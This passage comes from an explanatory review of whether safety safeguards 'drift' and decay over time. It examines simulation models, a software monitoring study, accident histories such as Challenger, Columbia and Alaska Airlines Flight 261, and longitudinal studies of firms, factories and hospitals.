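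The model also includes learning, in which each incident adds to a stock of knowledge that makes the procedures more effective. Learning did not stop the decline when production took priority. Better procedures reduced incidents, so managers had less reason to enforce the procedures, and much of the benefit had disappeared by month 36. Even extremely fast learning only delayed the loss. But learning combined with staffing for full compliance produced the lowest incident rate, and managers never had to step in to enforce the rules.

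Applying this directly to major accidents would be a stretch, because the simulated organization has several incidents a month to learn from and react to, and it runs for only three years. Lyneis and Madnick suggest that places with rare incidents are worse off, since production pressure continues there while warnings and learning dwindle. The simulation does give a reason to check in real records whether budgets follow last year's practice or the written requirements.

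### Standards that freeze

Learning has a more worrying effect in a model from *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices* (Bhardwaj and Akkermans, 2024). The model describes a company that operates something dangerous, such as an aircraft, and its regulator. As engineers come to understand the common faults, failures become rarer, so the regulator trusts the company more and cooperates with it more closely. Both then allow the capacity to prevent disasters to shrink. Industry standards also stop changing, because few failures remain to prompt an update. Bhardwaj and Akkermans attribute this to everyday cooperation that goes too far, not to corruption.

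Its supplement, *Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission*, lists about 30 equations and 43 parameters, most of which control the simulated company and its regulator. The model has no random element, and a disaster occurs as soon as the likelihood of a dangerous event exceeds the capacity to contain it. In the basic version, which covers ten years, a whistleblower speaks out in month 52 and the disaster follows around month 63. Standards then improve sharply, but the improvement later starts to fade.

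Much of the decline comes from the model's assumptions. One equation makes the company's operations less safe whenever the company could still become more productive. Another removes 1/120 of the industry's standards each month to represent old rules becoming obsolete as new components and uses appear. Without updates, about 63% of the standards would be gone after ten years.

Updating opposes that loss, but it slows as failures become rarer. The time needed to update the standards is 12/F months, where F is the number of common failures per month. Suppose S is the effectiveness of safety guidelines, from 0 to 1, and F = 1 − S, as in the basic version. If no whistleblower or disaster intervenes, updating and erosion balance when the level of industry standards, I, is

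I = S / (1 + 0.1/F).

Raising the guidelines' effectiveness from 70% to 95% cuts failures from 0.3 to 0.05 a month, but it also lowers the level at which standards settle from about 0.53 to about 0.32. The model therefore produces the confidence trap, in which an industry that understands its common faults better ends up with worse standards.

The 0.1 in the formula comes from the assumed erosion of 1/120 a month. If standards did not erode, I would equal S, and the better-informed industry would have the better standards. Freezing alone would only keep the standards where they were. So the trap depends largely on how fast rules become obsolete. The model doesn't measure that rate, which probably differs a great deal between a dam and a new kind of aircraft.

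Bhardwaj and Akkermans chose the parameter values so that the model would reproduce a known disaster at Alaska Airlines, so the basic version ends in disaster as expected. Their runs with other values are more informative. They varied each of the 12 most influential parameters by 10% in each direction, and a disaster still occurred in all 24 runs. Raising initial safety to the maximum only delayed the disaster.

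Larger changes did prevent it, at least within the ten years:

- Reducing the normal level of cooperation between regulator and company from 0.5 to 0.3 or less.
- Making whistleblowers speak out sooner, which took six separate warnings over the decade.
- Doubling the effect of engineers' safety knowledge on industry standards.

At the end of the run with doubled effect, the capacity to contain a dangerous event was 0.45 and its likelihood was 0.43, so a disaster was probably close. With less cooperation, the gap between desired and actual safety stopped growing. A run that cut cooperation to 0.2 and made milder changes to the other two also avoided disaster for the full ten years. Even a model that assumes erosion therefore permits long periods without a disaster, depending on how people respond.

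### Reading the margin

Each of these simulations tracks safety as a number at every step. Managers have no such number, and the indicators they use instead can mislead them. Marais and Leveson describe an Air Force system with a relief valve to prevent excess pressure and a second valve as a backup. An operator commanded the first valve to open, and the indicator lights came on, but they showed only that the valve had power. It had stayed shut. The operator saw no reason to use the backup, and the system exploded.

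Counts of reports can mislead as well. In an example Marais and Leveson cite, the US aviation regulator gave pilots immunity from prosecution if they reported near-collisions, and the number of reports tripled. After the regulator withdrew immunity, the number fell to about a sixth. The number of actual near-collisions presumably changed much less. A company that rewards workers for reporting few incidents can likewise look safer while learning less about its dangers.

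Even a perfect gauge might take too long to reveal a trend. In the eroding plant, the average loss is 0.5 units a year and the standard deviation is 2. An estimate of the average loss after T years has a standard error, or typical error, of 2/√T. By the usual standard of two standard errors, distinguishing this erosion from no trend would take 64 years of readings, but the average plant has an accident after 20 years. Reading the gauge every day would not shorten the wait, because the extra readings show daily changes in more detail but add almost no information about the long-run average.

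In software, unlike in most fields, people can count nearly everything a system does. Krasnovsky (2026) used software to measure movement toward a limit in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*. The test examined retries, in which a program repeats a failed request to another program. Retrying often works but adds load. In Krasnovsky's runs, 667 requests succeeded on the third attempt. Each retry is sensible by itself, like the small adjustments in Rasmussen's account, but too many can overload the system.

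Operators therefore limit the share of attempts that may be retries. If r is the current share and ρ is the limit, the margin is

m = ρ − r.

Krasnovsky compared two runs in which retries were limited to 50% of attempts. In each, 20 of 120 attempts were retries, or 16.7%, which left a margin of 33.3 percentage points. The share of retries had just fallen to 16.7% in one run and had just risen to it in the other, so a single reading of the margin cannot show whether a system is recovering or drifting.

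The margin can also shrink when nobody behaves differently. Krasnovsky lowered the limit from 50% to 20%, which reduced the margin to 3.3 points although the software ran as before. The same happens when a regulator tightens a rule and violations jump. Detecting drift therefore requires recording changes in the rules separately from changes in the work.

Reorganization also makes monitoring harder. During the tests, Krasnovsky split, merged and replaced parts of the software, so a counter could lose its meaning halfway through. A monitor that ignored these changes could make only 129 of 362 assessments, and was wrong in 48 of them about whether the system was within its limits. A monitor that tracked which new parts did the work of old ones made 304 assessments, all correct. Companies reorganize too, and few keep records that would let an outsider compare a merged department's inspections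 with those of its predecessors.

The choice of scale matters even when the counts are reliable. In a separate experiment with 250 pairs of runs, Krasnovsky gradually shifted computing work between components. The ratios between the components' shares of the work revealed the shift about 50 seconds earlier on average than the shares themselves did, but they also gave nine false alarms rather than six.

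These tests were brief and artificial, with scripted faults and eight retry runs of about three minutes each. The method also leaves out the pressures that make people accept more retries. Krasnovsky can calculate how much further the software would have to move in its current direction to reach a limit, but has not shown that the software tends to keep moving that way.

The limits were administrative choices, and Krasnovsky has not yet established how they relate to actual service failures. Engineers could find out by overloading a test copy of the software until it breaks. An airline can't do the same with skipped inspections, so it has to infer where its boundary lies from near misses and other airlines' accidents.

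## What do the best-known accidents show about drift?

Much of the evidence for drift comes from accident investigations, whose records let researchers trace decisions over many years. The most famous accidents involved both safeguards that had once worked but weakened and safeguards that were poor from the start.

### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings, which kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets, had failed. Engineers had seen damage to these seals for years. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports seal erosion on 14 of the 24 earlier missions, including nine of the last ten.

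A presidential commission concluded that managers under pressure to keep the schedule had knowingly taken a chance in launching Challenger and had broken NASA's rules. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she accepted this explanation at first and chose the launch as an example of misconduct. She picked the three most controversial violations to study in depth. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that the actions she had taken for violations had followed NASA's rules.

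After heavy O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager waived it before each of the remaining flights. Commission members mistook this for ignoring a rule that should have stopped the launches. At NASA, though, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that engineers had completed it and allowed an exception. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, was astonished to find "acceptable risk" on the boosters' engineering charts, and compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. Before the first flight, NASA had required engineers, in a written procedure, to judge whether the risks left after every precaution were acceptable.

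Damaged hardware therefore became normal at NASA while people followed the rules. After a flight, engineers would find damage and treat it as a possible danger. They would then analyze it, conclude that the joint could tolerate it, and reclassify it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical limit, and the safe flight that followed turned the limit into a precedent. Managers and engineers made these decisions together, and the engineers who later opposed *Challenger*'s launch had drawn up the charts that supported them.

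The warnings were hard to interpret as they arrived. A flight would come back with damage, engineers would make a fix, and several clean flights would follow. Once damage became frequent, it came to seem routine. Senior reviewers saw little of the detail, because day-long arguments over thick packages of charts were cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top. Money was also short. One manager told Vaughan of spending far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the joints, because a sunken booster cost much more than an eroded O-ring.

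Schedule pressure explains less than the commission thought. NASA delayed launches so often that the press criticized it, and the same booster engineers had earlier initiated a two-month delay. On the night before the launch, with a forecast of about −1 °C, engineers at the contractor objected that they had too little data on the seals below 12 °C. Managers asked them for evidence of danger, and the launch went ahead. Vaughan interprets this as conformity to NASA's usual way of making decisions. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had objected most strongly, read her manuscript and complained, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because if everyone was conforming, it is hard to explain why some people objected.

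*Challenger* is only partly a case of decay. The joint was badly designed from the start, and NASA had no sound limit on erosion to abandon, because engineers were setting the limit as the flights went on. The risk might have been the same on every flight. If each launch had a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. The 24 successes were weak grounds for confidence, because by the usual 95% standard they rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight.

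The response to damage did weaken. In 1977 Leon Ray, a NASA technician, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. After the Challenger disaster, a booster manager explained that people had come to expect erosion and no longer considered it an anomaly. The danger probably rose when NASA relied on past launches to justify one in colder conditions than any before.

*Columbia* fits the idea of decay more closely, because NASA had a stricter standard and relaxed it. The shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, because insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch. Foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions. NASA originally classified foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, then downgraded it to an "action item" months before the disaster.

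Sedlar and colleagues also describe a count by Dillon and colleagues, who found that reported anomalies fell in the years before each shuttle disaster. Dillon's team suspects that people had stopped reporting familiar problems. But reports could also have fallen because engineers had solved some of those problems, so we can't tell from the count alone whether safety was getting worse.

### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

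On January 31, 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people aboard. A long screw in the aircraft's tail turned inside a nut to tilt the horizontal stabilizer, the small rear wing that controls whether the nose points up or down. The threads of the nut, which was softer than the screw, had worn away. The NTSB, the agency that investigates US transport accidents, attributed the wear to insufficient grease.

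The airline's maintenance records show how the time allowed between greasings changed:

| Date | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|
| March 1985 | 700 |
| March 1987 | 500 |
| July 1988 | 1,000 |
| February 1991 | 1,200 |
| December 1994 | 1,600 |
| July 1996 | about 2,550 (eight months) |
| April 2000, after the crash | 650 |

Some of these extensions were side effects of less frequent routine checks, and happened without anyone having to decide that the screw needed less grease. From 1988 the airline greased the screw at every eighth check, so when the gap between checks grew from 125 hours to 150 and then 200, the greasing interval grew from 1,000 hours to 1,200 and then 1,600.

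The officially recommended interval also grew. The manufacturer had specified 300 to 350 hours in 1964 and later recommended 600 to 900. In 1996, new guidance from the industry and the manufacturer allowed 3,600. That figure came from extending a whole package of tasks without analyzing each one, considering the earlier recommendation, or consulting the design engineers. Alaska's 2,550 hours therefore looked cautious next to the current recommendation, although it was about three to four times the older one.

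A longer interval leaves less room for mistakes. If mechanics miss one greasing on a 700-hour schedule, the screw goes 1,400 hours without fresh grease. On Alaska's final schedule, it would go about 5,100. Something like a missed greasing probably happened. The mechanic responsible for the last greasing, in September 1999, estimated that the job took about an hour, but Boeing estimates that it takes 4.5 hours of work. Mechanics at that base usually did it outdoors in the evening, from the basket of a lift truck. According to *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, an account of the accident by the US Federal Aviation Administration, dry residue had plugged the passage that carried grease to the threads.

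Another safeguard should have caught the wear. Mechanics periodically measured the play between the screw and the nut, and had to replace the nut if the play exceeded 0.040 inch. Dekker reports that the time between measurements grew from 5,000 hours in 1985 to about 6,400 in 1988 and 9,550 in 1996. In 1997 the play on the accident aircraft measured exactly 0.040 inch. Several days later mechanics measured again, got a lower reading, and returned the aircraft to service without replacing the nut. They did not check the play again before the crash. Investigators later found the measurement unreliable, and the airline's only tool for it was homemade. Before the accident, no rule required anyone to record the results, so nobody could see how fast the threads were wearing.

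Dekker treats the crash as a model case of drift. Each extension of the inspection intervals seemed reasonable to the people who made it, and he writes that nobody broke a rule in making them. But The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reported that investigators found the FAA had allowed the extensions without good reason and had supervised the airline poorly for at least several years. The airline's 1997 switch to a different grease was less orderly, since the form for the change lacked required signatures and the manufacturer had not finished testing the product. But the NTSB blamed too little grease, not the new type.

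Working safeguards clearly weakened at Alaska Airlines, but the size of the change depends on the starting point. The final maintenance interval was 8.5 times as long as the manufacturer's 300 hours, where Dekker starts, and 3.6 times as long as the airline's own 1985 interval of 700 hours. Dekker also gives the 1987 interval as 1,000 hours, but it was 500 in the maintenance records, so his account omits the one time the airline shortened the interval.

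Part of the weakness also came from the original design. The DC-8, an earlier airliner, had two of these screws. The DC-9, from which Flight 261's aircraft was developed, had one, and its designers' fault analysis did not account for the complete loss of the nut's threads. The first DC-9s flew without any regular check for wear. The manufacturer introduced one after finding excessive wear in 1966, so this safeguard improved safety before it weakened.

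### The Black Hawk shootdown

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq after mistaking them for Iraqi ones. The attack killed 26 people, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors. An Air Force radar plane was controlling the fighters. Some controllers aboard knew the helicopters were American, but nobody warned the pilots, according to a 1994 New York Times report reproduced in US Deadly Events' *1994 — April 14, Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks*. The National Interest's *Tragedy* adds that the day's flight orders had no detailed information about the helicopters, so the controller did not pass any to the fighters.

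Snook attributes the accident to practical drift. Planners had written rules for a situation in which all the units had to coordinate closely. On most days the units barely affected one another, so each adapted the rules to its own work. For example, Army helicopters regularly entered the no-fly zone before fighters had searched it, although written orders required the fighters to go first. The helicopter crews also kept using an identification code inside the zone that applied only outside it. These habits caused no disaster until the units had to coordinate within minutes, and each assumed that the others were following the written rules.

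In Snook's account, every unit can have sensible habits, which become dangerous when someone in another group doesn't know about them and relies on the written procedures. A company could therefore have practical drift without any unit cutting corners, whereas in Rasmussen's model, work moves toward a boundary because people are trying to save money and effort.

The shootdown fits the idea of decay fairly well, because coordination over Iraq had weakened since planners designed it. But some of the safeguards may never have worked. The helicopter crews apparently never learned that a separate code applied inside the zone, so their failure to use it would not be an example of decay.

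Leveson, Allen and Storey analyzed the same accident with a different model, which explains accidents by inadequate control at each level of an organization. Their explanation does not require that control was ever adequate. The events fit both accounts, so we cannot choose between them from one accident.

### The 737 MAX and Zeebrugge

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The software relied on one sensor at a time although the aircraft had two, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. During development, Boeing had also given the software much more power to move the tail than originally planned.

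For decades, the FAA had let manufacturers' employees do some of the work of certifying aircraft because it lacked the staff to do it all. Under the older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers at Boeing, who reported directly to it. From 2009, a program the FAA had created in 2005 let Boeing choose the engineers and put its own managers between them and the FAA. Like the changes at Alaska, this was an approved step that made a check less independent.

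The software was new, so no earlier, safer version had decayed. The new arrangement may have made it easier for a bad design to get through, but it also covered aircraft that had no such flaw. Estimating the arrangement's effect would require comparing designs certified under the old and new arrangements, and there are too few new airliners for a precise answer.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* is a weaker example of decay. It capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain could not see them from the bridge. Company procedure was to assume the ship was ready unless somebody reported a problem. Captains had asked for indicator lights, but managers had refused. The company's ferries had sailed with open doors before and survived. Pressure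 to leave port quickly made matters worse, but the procedure was a poor safeguard from the start because it did not require anyone to confirm that the doors were closed.

### Thirty-three studies of normalized deviance

Many researchers have applied Vaughan's idea to other workplaces. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 works, and kept 33 on safety in high-risk industries. They excluded papers that discussed only the space shuttles. Fourteen of the 33 were about healthcare, and nine were about energy, chemicals and similar industries. The other ten included work on aviation, railways, firefighting and food processing.

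Most of the examples are mundane. Clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient is fully awake to free the operating room sooner. Some train drivers travel whole journeys under cautionary signals, so the signals give them little information. Experienced pilots get used to flying in bad weather and take more risks in it than novices do. Motives vary. Some healthcare workers depart from a procedure to spare a patient discomfort, and some firefighters go without protective equipment that they think slows a rescue. According to one paper on the oil and gas industry, shortcuts rarely lead to serious accidents, which helps explain why people repeat them.

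Sedlar and colleagues sorted the relevant passages into seven themes and drew a diagram of how they interact. Pressure to produce encourages a shortcut, nothing bad happens, people lose their sense of the risk, and the shortcut becomes the new starting point. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Loss of a sense of risk appeared in eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries but only three of the 14 on healthcare. These counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, so they don't show that nurses stay more alert to danger than refinery workers.

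The evidence behind the themes is thin. Most of the papers were conceptual. Twenty-one used secondary data, and seven of the rest were case studies. The review did not grade the papers' quality, and one person did all the coding. Sedlar and colleagues describe their model as preliminary and untested, and recommend experiments in which researchers vary one factor in a fictional scenario and measure how people respond.

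The search also favored papers where someone had already decided that the concept applied. Such papers would rarely include a hospital where staff took shortcuts for a year and then corrected themselves. The review shows that researchers in very different industries recognize the pattern and suspect similar causes, but it cannot show how common the pattern is or whether workplaces that have it go on to have more accidents.

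### The organizations that did not fail

The main objection to all this evidence is selection on the outcome, meaning that the cases were chosen because they ended in disaster. Suppose 1% of organizations will have a disaster, and investigators would find signs of drift, such as skipped checks and relaxed limits, in 95% of those that do and 80% of those that don't. The signs would then be weak evidence of danger, because an organization that showed them would have about a 1.2% chance of disaster, compared with 1% for all organizations.

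| | Signs of drift | No signs |
|---|---|---|
| Will have a disaster | 95 | 5 |
| Will not | 7,920 | 1,980 |

Of the 8,015 organizations with signs of drift, 95 will fail, so finding the signs raises the estimated chance of failure only from 1% to 1.2%. Finding no signs would be more informative, since only 5 of the 1,985 organizations without them will fail, or about 0.25%.

If instead only 10% of the organizations that stay safe showed signs of drift, finding the signs would raise the estimate to 8.8%, and an inspector would have good reason to worry. Accident investigations supply only the top row of the table, which is identical in both examples. Researchers therefore cannot learn which example is closer to the truth by studying disasters alone, no matter how many they study.

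Hindsight also makes the top row unreliable. People who know the outcome look for decisions that led to it, and in any large organization they will find some. Vaughan documents this in the *Challenger* investigation. The commission examined engineering charts only for the boosters, so the phrase "acceptable risk" seemed to reflect a problem specific to them, although more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same official hazard category. Fifteen working engineers joined the conference call the night before the launch, and the commission heard from the seven who had opposed launching but from none who had favored it.

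Other airlines provide a rough comparison group for Alaska. Many of them greased the jackscrew more often, according to the Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). The damage in the wreckage was also worse than anything FAA inspectors had found on aircraft still in service. This makes Alaska's long lubrication interval a more credible cause than it would be if every airline had used it. It does not show how much the interval raised the risk, because one crash is too few to estimate a rate and the airlines may have differed in other ways.

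### Is drift a useful idea?

Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, call accidents the most interesting and "least useful" things that safety researchers study. Researchers usually get their facts secondhand from investigators, who have already filtered them, and each accident allows too many interpretations to test a theory. An accident is also by definition an unusual result, and studying only the day it happened cannot reveal what made that day different. Rae and colleagues therefore want researchers to watch ordinary work instead.

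Rae and colleagues also complain that safety researchers keep applying popular theories without deriving predictions that could prove wrong. Their examples include normal accident theory, and the complaint applies to drift as well. Writers describe both the NASA and Iraq cases as drift, although NASA's engineers followed their procedures and the units over Iraq departed from theirs. If drift can include both following and breaking the rules, it is hard to think of an accident that would not qualify.

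Stoop goes further in *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018), calling drift a "mystifying construct". He objects that it assumes an ideal way of working, fixed in advance, and treats any departure from it as the explanation for an accident. The histories partly support him, since NASA had no ideal limit on O-ring erosion to depart from, and the amount of drift at Alaska Airlines depends on which schedule one takes as the ideal. He also argues that the concept leaves out engineering design and the economic reasons why people optimize their work. The objection about economics is hard to reconcile with Dekker, who names scarcity and competition as the forces behind drift.

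A narrower dispute is whether incident counts can predict disaster. Dekker (2014), in *Employees*, argues that they predict it poorly in very safe industries, where the larger accidents follow normal work that nobody would have reported as an incident. He cites a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, in which lower rates of reported incidents went with higher rates of death (a correlation of −0.82). One possible reason is that workers keep quiet where bosses dislike bad news.

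In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) rejects the idea that serious accidents arrive without adequate warning. He writes that warning systems are imperfect, but there are always signals, such as near misses, for people who know what to look for. He criticizes a wider movement that includes Dekker, arguing that no published, peer-reviewed evidence shows whether its proposals make anyone safer.

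The Alaska records give Cooper some support. In 1984 the manufacturer told airlines about three assemblies that operators had replaced early because of severe wear, and blamed poor greasing. In 1990 another airline reported a nut that had worn past the limit after 5,780 flight hours. But these warnings are easy to pick out now because we know which part failed in the crash, so "always" has the same weakness as the claim that drift precedes every disaster. To judge whether anyone could have told these warnings apart from the rest, we would need a record of all the warnings that maintenance managers received in those years, including those that no accident followed.

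### What a case history can establish

Defenders of case histories can accept the argument about selection and reply that case histories are meant to show how a process works, not how often it occurs. A doctor who traces one patient's poisoning to a particular plant has learned that the plant can poison people, even without knowing how many people eat it and stay well.

A single case can also contain many observations. Vaughan could draw on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, and she followed the decisions about the boosters launch by launch from 1977 to 1985. She abandoned her first explanation because the records contradicted it, which could not have happened if she had merely fitted a story to a known outcome. She then sent the manuscript to the people she had interviewed. Apart from Boisjoly's complaint, they corrected mainly minor facts, and nobody disputed her conclusions.

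This reply is enough to show that drift can happen. In the *Columbia*, Alaska and Black Hawk accidents, people relaxed a standard in three quite different settings, and the mechanism can be followed step by step in each case. The reply does not support Dekker's claim that drift is the greatest remaining risk in aerospace, because that is a claim about frequency. It also does not show that efforts to stop drift usually fail.

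Once researchers know the mechanism, they know what to measure elsewhere. Vaughan later compared NASA with air traffic control. After the Alaska crash, the FAA required airlines to measure the wear on these screws and report the results to Boeing. Those reports include aircraft that never crashed, which accident investigations leave out.

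## What do studies that follow many organizations over time find?

Some researchers avoid selection on the outcome by choosing a group of organizations first and recording what happens to all of them, whether or not they have a disaster. They have done this with drug companies, hospitals, pizza stores and organizations that launch rockets. Most measured attention, skill or compliance with rules, which change often enough for researchers to count the changes.

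### Drug companies after a serious error

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, studied the firms that introduced drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States from 1997 to 2004. Of these 146 firms, 48 had a serious drug error in those years, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. Such an error can force a company to withdraw a drug or add a boxed warning to its label, or lead the FDA to reject a new drug.

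The researchers could not observe attention to safety directly, so they inferred it from what companies did. They treated more drug testing and more scientific articles on new clinical trials as signs of a focus on safety, and more patent applications as a sign of a focus on innovation.

After a serious error, drug companies tested more, published more about their trials and applied for significantly fewer patents. Polidoro adds in *Why Organizations Forget What They Learn From Failures* (2016) that the extra attention extended to the company's other drugs, which matters because a regulator might have demanded any extra trials of the faulty drug.

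Both effects then faded. The researchers blame staff turnover, new executives, reorganizations, pressure from investors and long periods without an error. Polidoro says that just after an error, a company holds a product back until somebody shows that it is safe, but later it launches unless somebody shows that the product is unsafe.

They call this oscillation because safety and innovation moved in opposite directions and then back. Polidoro told UT Austin News that no data point in the sample showed a company giving both equal attention. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, by Liu and Triantis, builds on the idea with a simulation but adds no data.

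The evidence is stronger for forgetting than for a full cycle of learning, forgetting and learning again. Over eight years, 48 of the 146 firms had at least one error. If every firm had the same constant chance of an error, that chance would be about 5% a year, and only about nine firms would have had two or more errors. Few firms could therefore have completed the cycle in that time. The idea of a repeating cycle came from NASA, which had two shuttle disasters 17 years apart.

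An improvement that fades is also different from a decline, because a company that doubles its testing after an error and then returns to its old level is no worse off than before the error. The measures also track effort, which may not match the level of danger. New drugs take many years to develop, so an error in 2003 could come from decisions made before the study began.

### Between inspections

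FDA inspectors visit drug factories repeatedly and record how well the factories follow the routines that protect product quality. Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012) used these records to study factories around the world in *Decay, shock, and renewal*. They found that adherence to the routines tended to decay and that inspections halted the decay. The University of Illinois News Bureau reported that the decay was widespread even under strict regulation.

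This is some of the best evidence that safeguards weaken unless someone maintains them. Inspection dates record upkeep independently of how the factory performed, so researchers don't have to infer good upkeep from good results. The paper's subtitle refers to "process entropy", but its explanation involves people's habits and outside checks and doesn't need the second law of thermodynamics.

The factories also differed greatly in how much they decayed, so a factory's age doesn't determine its condition. Mergers appeared to cause decay and acquisitions to halt it. This may be because a buyer imposes its own checks, while merging partners have to reconcile two sets of routines.

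The model uses the logarithm of the time since the last inspection, as the paper's *Erratum* shows, so each doubling of that time has the same effect. A factory would slip as much between its second and fourth years without an inspection as between its first and second. If that form is right, decay slows over time, and it would be wrong to project the first year's slippage over decades.

Two features of inspections could distort the result. An inspector who returns after four years has more records to search than one who returns after two, and so may find more faults even if the factory hasn't changed. But if the FDA returns sooner to factories it distrusts, long gaps between inspections will be more common at good factories, which would hide some of the decay. Random inspection dates would remove only the second problem.

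### Knowledge that fades

Organizations can also lose the ability to do a job well. Economists often model this with a stock of knowledge K that grows with each week's production and loses a fixed share each week:

K(t) = λK(t − 1) + q(t),

where q(t) is the week's output and λ is the share of old knowledge that survives the week. Suppose λ is 0.97. If production stops for half a year, less than half of the knowledge remains. If production continues at a steady rate q, knowledge rises until it reaches about 33q and stays there, because practice replaces what people forget. Forgetting every week is thus compatible with no long-run decline.

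Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, looked for such losses in 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania. The stores belonged to one chain but had ten owners, and the researchers followed them weekly for a year and a half. The cost per pizza fell as stores gained experience, but the knowledge behind the savings depreciated quickly. That knowledge spread only between stores with the same owner.

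The result supports the claim that organizations forget without upkeep, though it concerns cost rather than safety. Safety might be more vulnerable to forgetting, because pizza makers practice all day, while the crew of a chemical plant may never have used the procedure for a major leak. Without drills, q for that procedure is zero and the crew's knowledge of it only shrinks.

Apparent forgetting can also have another cause. An influential study by the economist Lanier Benkard found that forgetting was important in the production of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski later reexamined the L-1011 and studied the MD-80, the aircraft family that includes the plane used for Alaska Flight 261 (described in Clement, 2011, *Is forgetting a problem?*). Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analyzed MD-80 costs at the manufacturer in the 1980s, so they knew what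 had disrupted the assembly line.

They first examined strikes, during which supervisors kept building aircraft without the production workers. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal, which suggests that a few workers got rusty but the organization kept its knowledge. They then added strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft to their model. Grounded aircraft matter because their airlines may demand parts from unfinished planes. These factors explained the MD-80's costs very well. At Lockheed, where they had to use a substitute measure of parts shortages, the same factors left a much smaller role for forgetting.

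The same mistake is easy to make with safety. An inspector who finds that mechanics have been skipping a check might conclude that they have forgotten why it matters, when they are skipping it because the airline has hired too few mechanics. More training would help if they had forgotten, but it would do little about a staff shortage.

### Clean hands and infected lines

*The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance* covers 42,349 occasions when intensive care staff should have cleaned their hands. Compliance was stable until the workload approached 30 such occasions an hour, then fell significantly. This fits the assumption in Lyneis and Madnick's simulation that workers skip procedures when work piles up. But these changes in compliance happen within a day, so the study is little evidence of whether the hospital is getting worse from year to year.

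A smaller study, *What are the predictors of hand hygiene compliance*, recorded 712 occasions for hand cleaning in four intensive care units. Staff cleaned their hands on 52% of occasions in the morning, 58% in the afternoon and 83% at night, although the night figure comes from only 69 occasions. Compliance did not get steadily worse through the day, but different people may have worked different shifts, so the study cannot show whether individual nurses tire. Staff also cleaned their hands more often when doing so protected themselves (62%) than when it protected the patient (43%).

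Infection programs allow a longer view. A central line is a tube into a large vein, and bacteria that enter through it can cause a dangerous infection of the blood. *An educational program for decreasing catheter-related bloodstream infections in intensive care units* reports on one attempt to prevent such infections:

| Year | Infections | Patient-days in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, before the program | 4 | 1,171 |
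| 2011, first year after | 0 | 1,157 |
| 2012 | 1 | 1,722 |
| 2013 | 1 | 1,438 |
| 2014 | 1 | 1,598 |

The researchers concluded that the improvement had not lasted, since none of the last three years differed significantly from 2009. But each comparison was between one infection and four, so it had little chance of detecting a real difference. Together, the three years had 3 infections in 4,758 patient-days, less than a fifth of the 2009 rate, and a contrast at least that strong would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The absence of infections in 2011 is also weaker evidence of a later relapse than it seems, because even if the infection rate had been the same from 2011 to 2014, all three infections would have fallen outside 2011 about half the time.

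The figures therefore fit a lasting improvement better than a relapse. However, hospitals tend to start programs after a bad year, and a bad year is usually followed by a better one even if nobody does anything.

A children's heart unit in Ohio reduced its central-line infections and kept them low for a while. Gauntt, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Sustaining Improvements in CLABSI Reduction in a Pediatric Cardiac Intensive Care Unit*, report that infections fell from 1.52 per 1,000 days of central-line use in 2018 to 0.37 in 2020 and 0.32 in 2021. The unit once went 389 days without one. Staff practiced using the lines under supervision and audited one another's work. They also used central lines less, which lowers the risk without requiring anyone to be more careful.

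This unit also started from a rate it considered unacceptably high, so some of the fall may have been luck. The result still counts against the idea that safety gains always fade quickly, though the researchers claim only that the reduction lasted a year, in a unit that kept checking. By contrast, Medicover Hospital tracked how much handrub its staff used from 2022 to 2024, but nobody analyzed the figures or gave staff feedback on them, according to *Changes in Alcohol-Based Handrub Usage Among Hospital Staff*, a study from January 2026.

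### What people learn from a near miss

Attention fades partly because people draw the wrong lesson from a narrow escape. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes a flight of the space shuttle *Atlantis*, before the *Columbia* disaster, in which a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and little investigation followed. After insulation destroyed *Columbia*, investigators recommended 29 changes.

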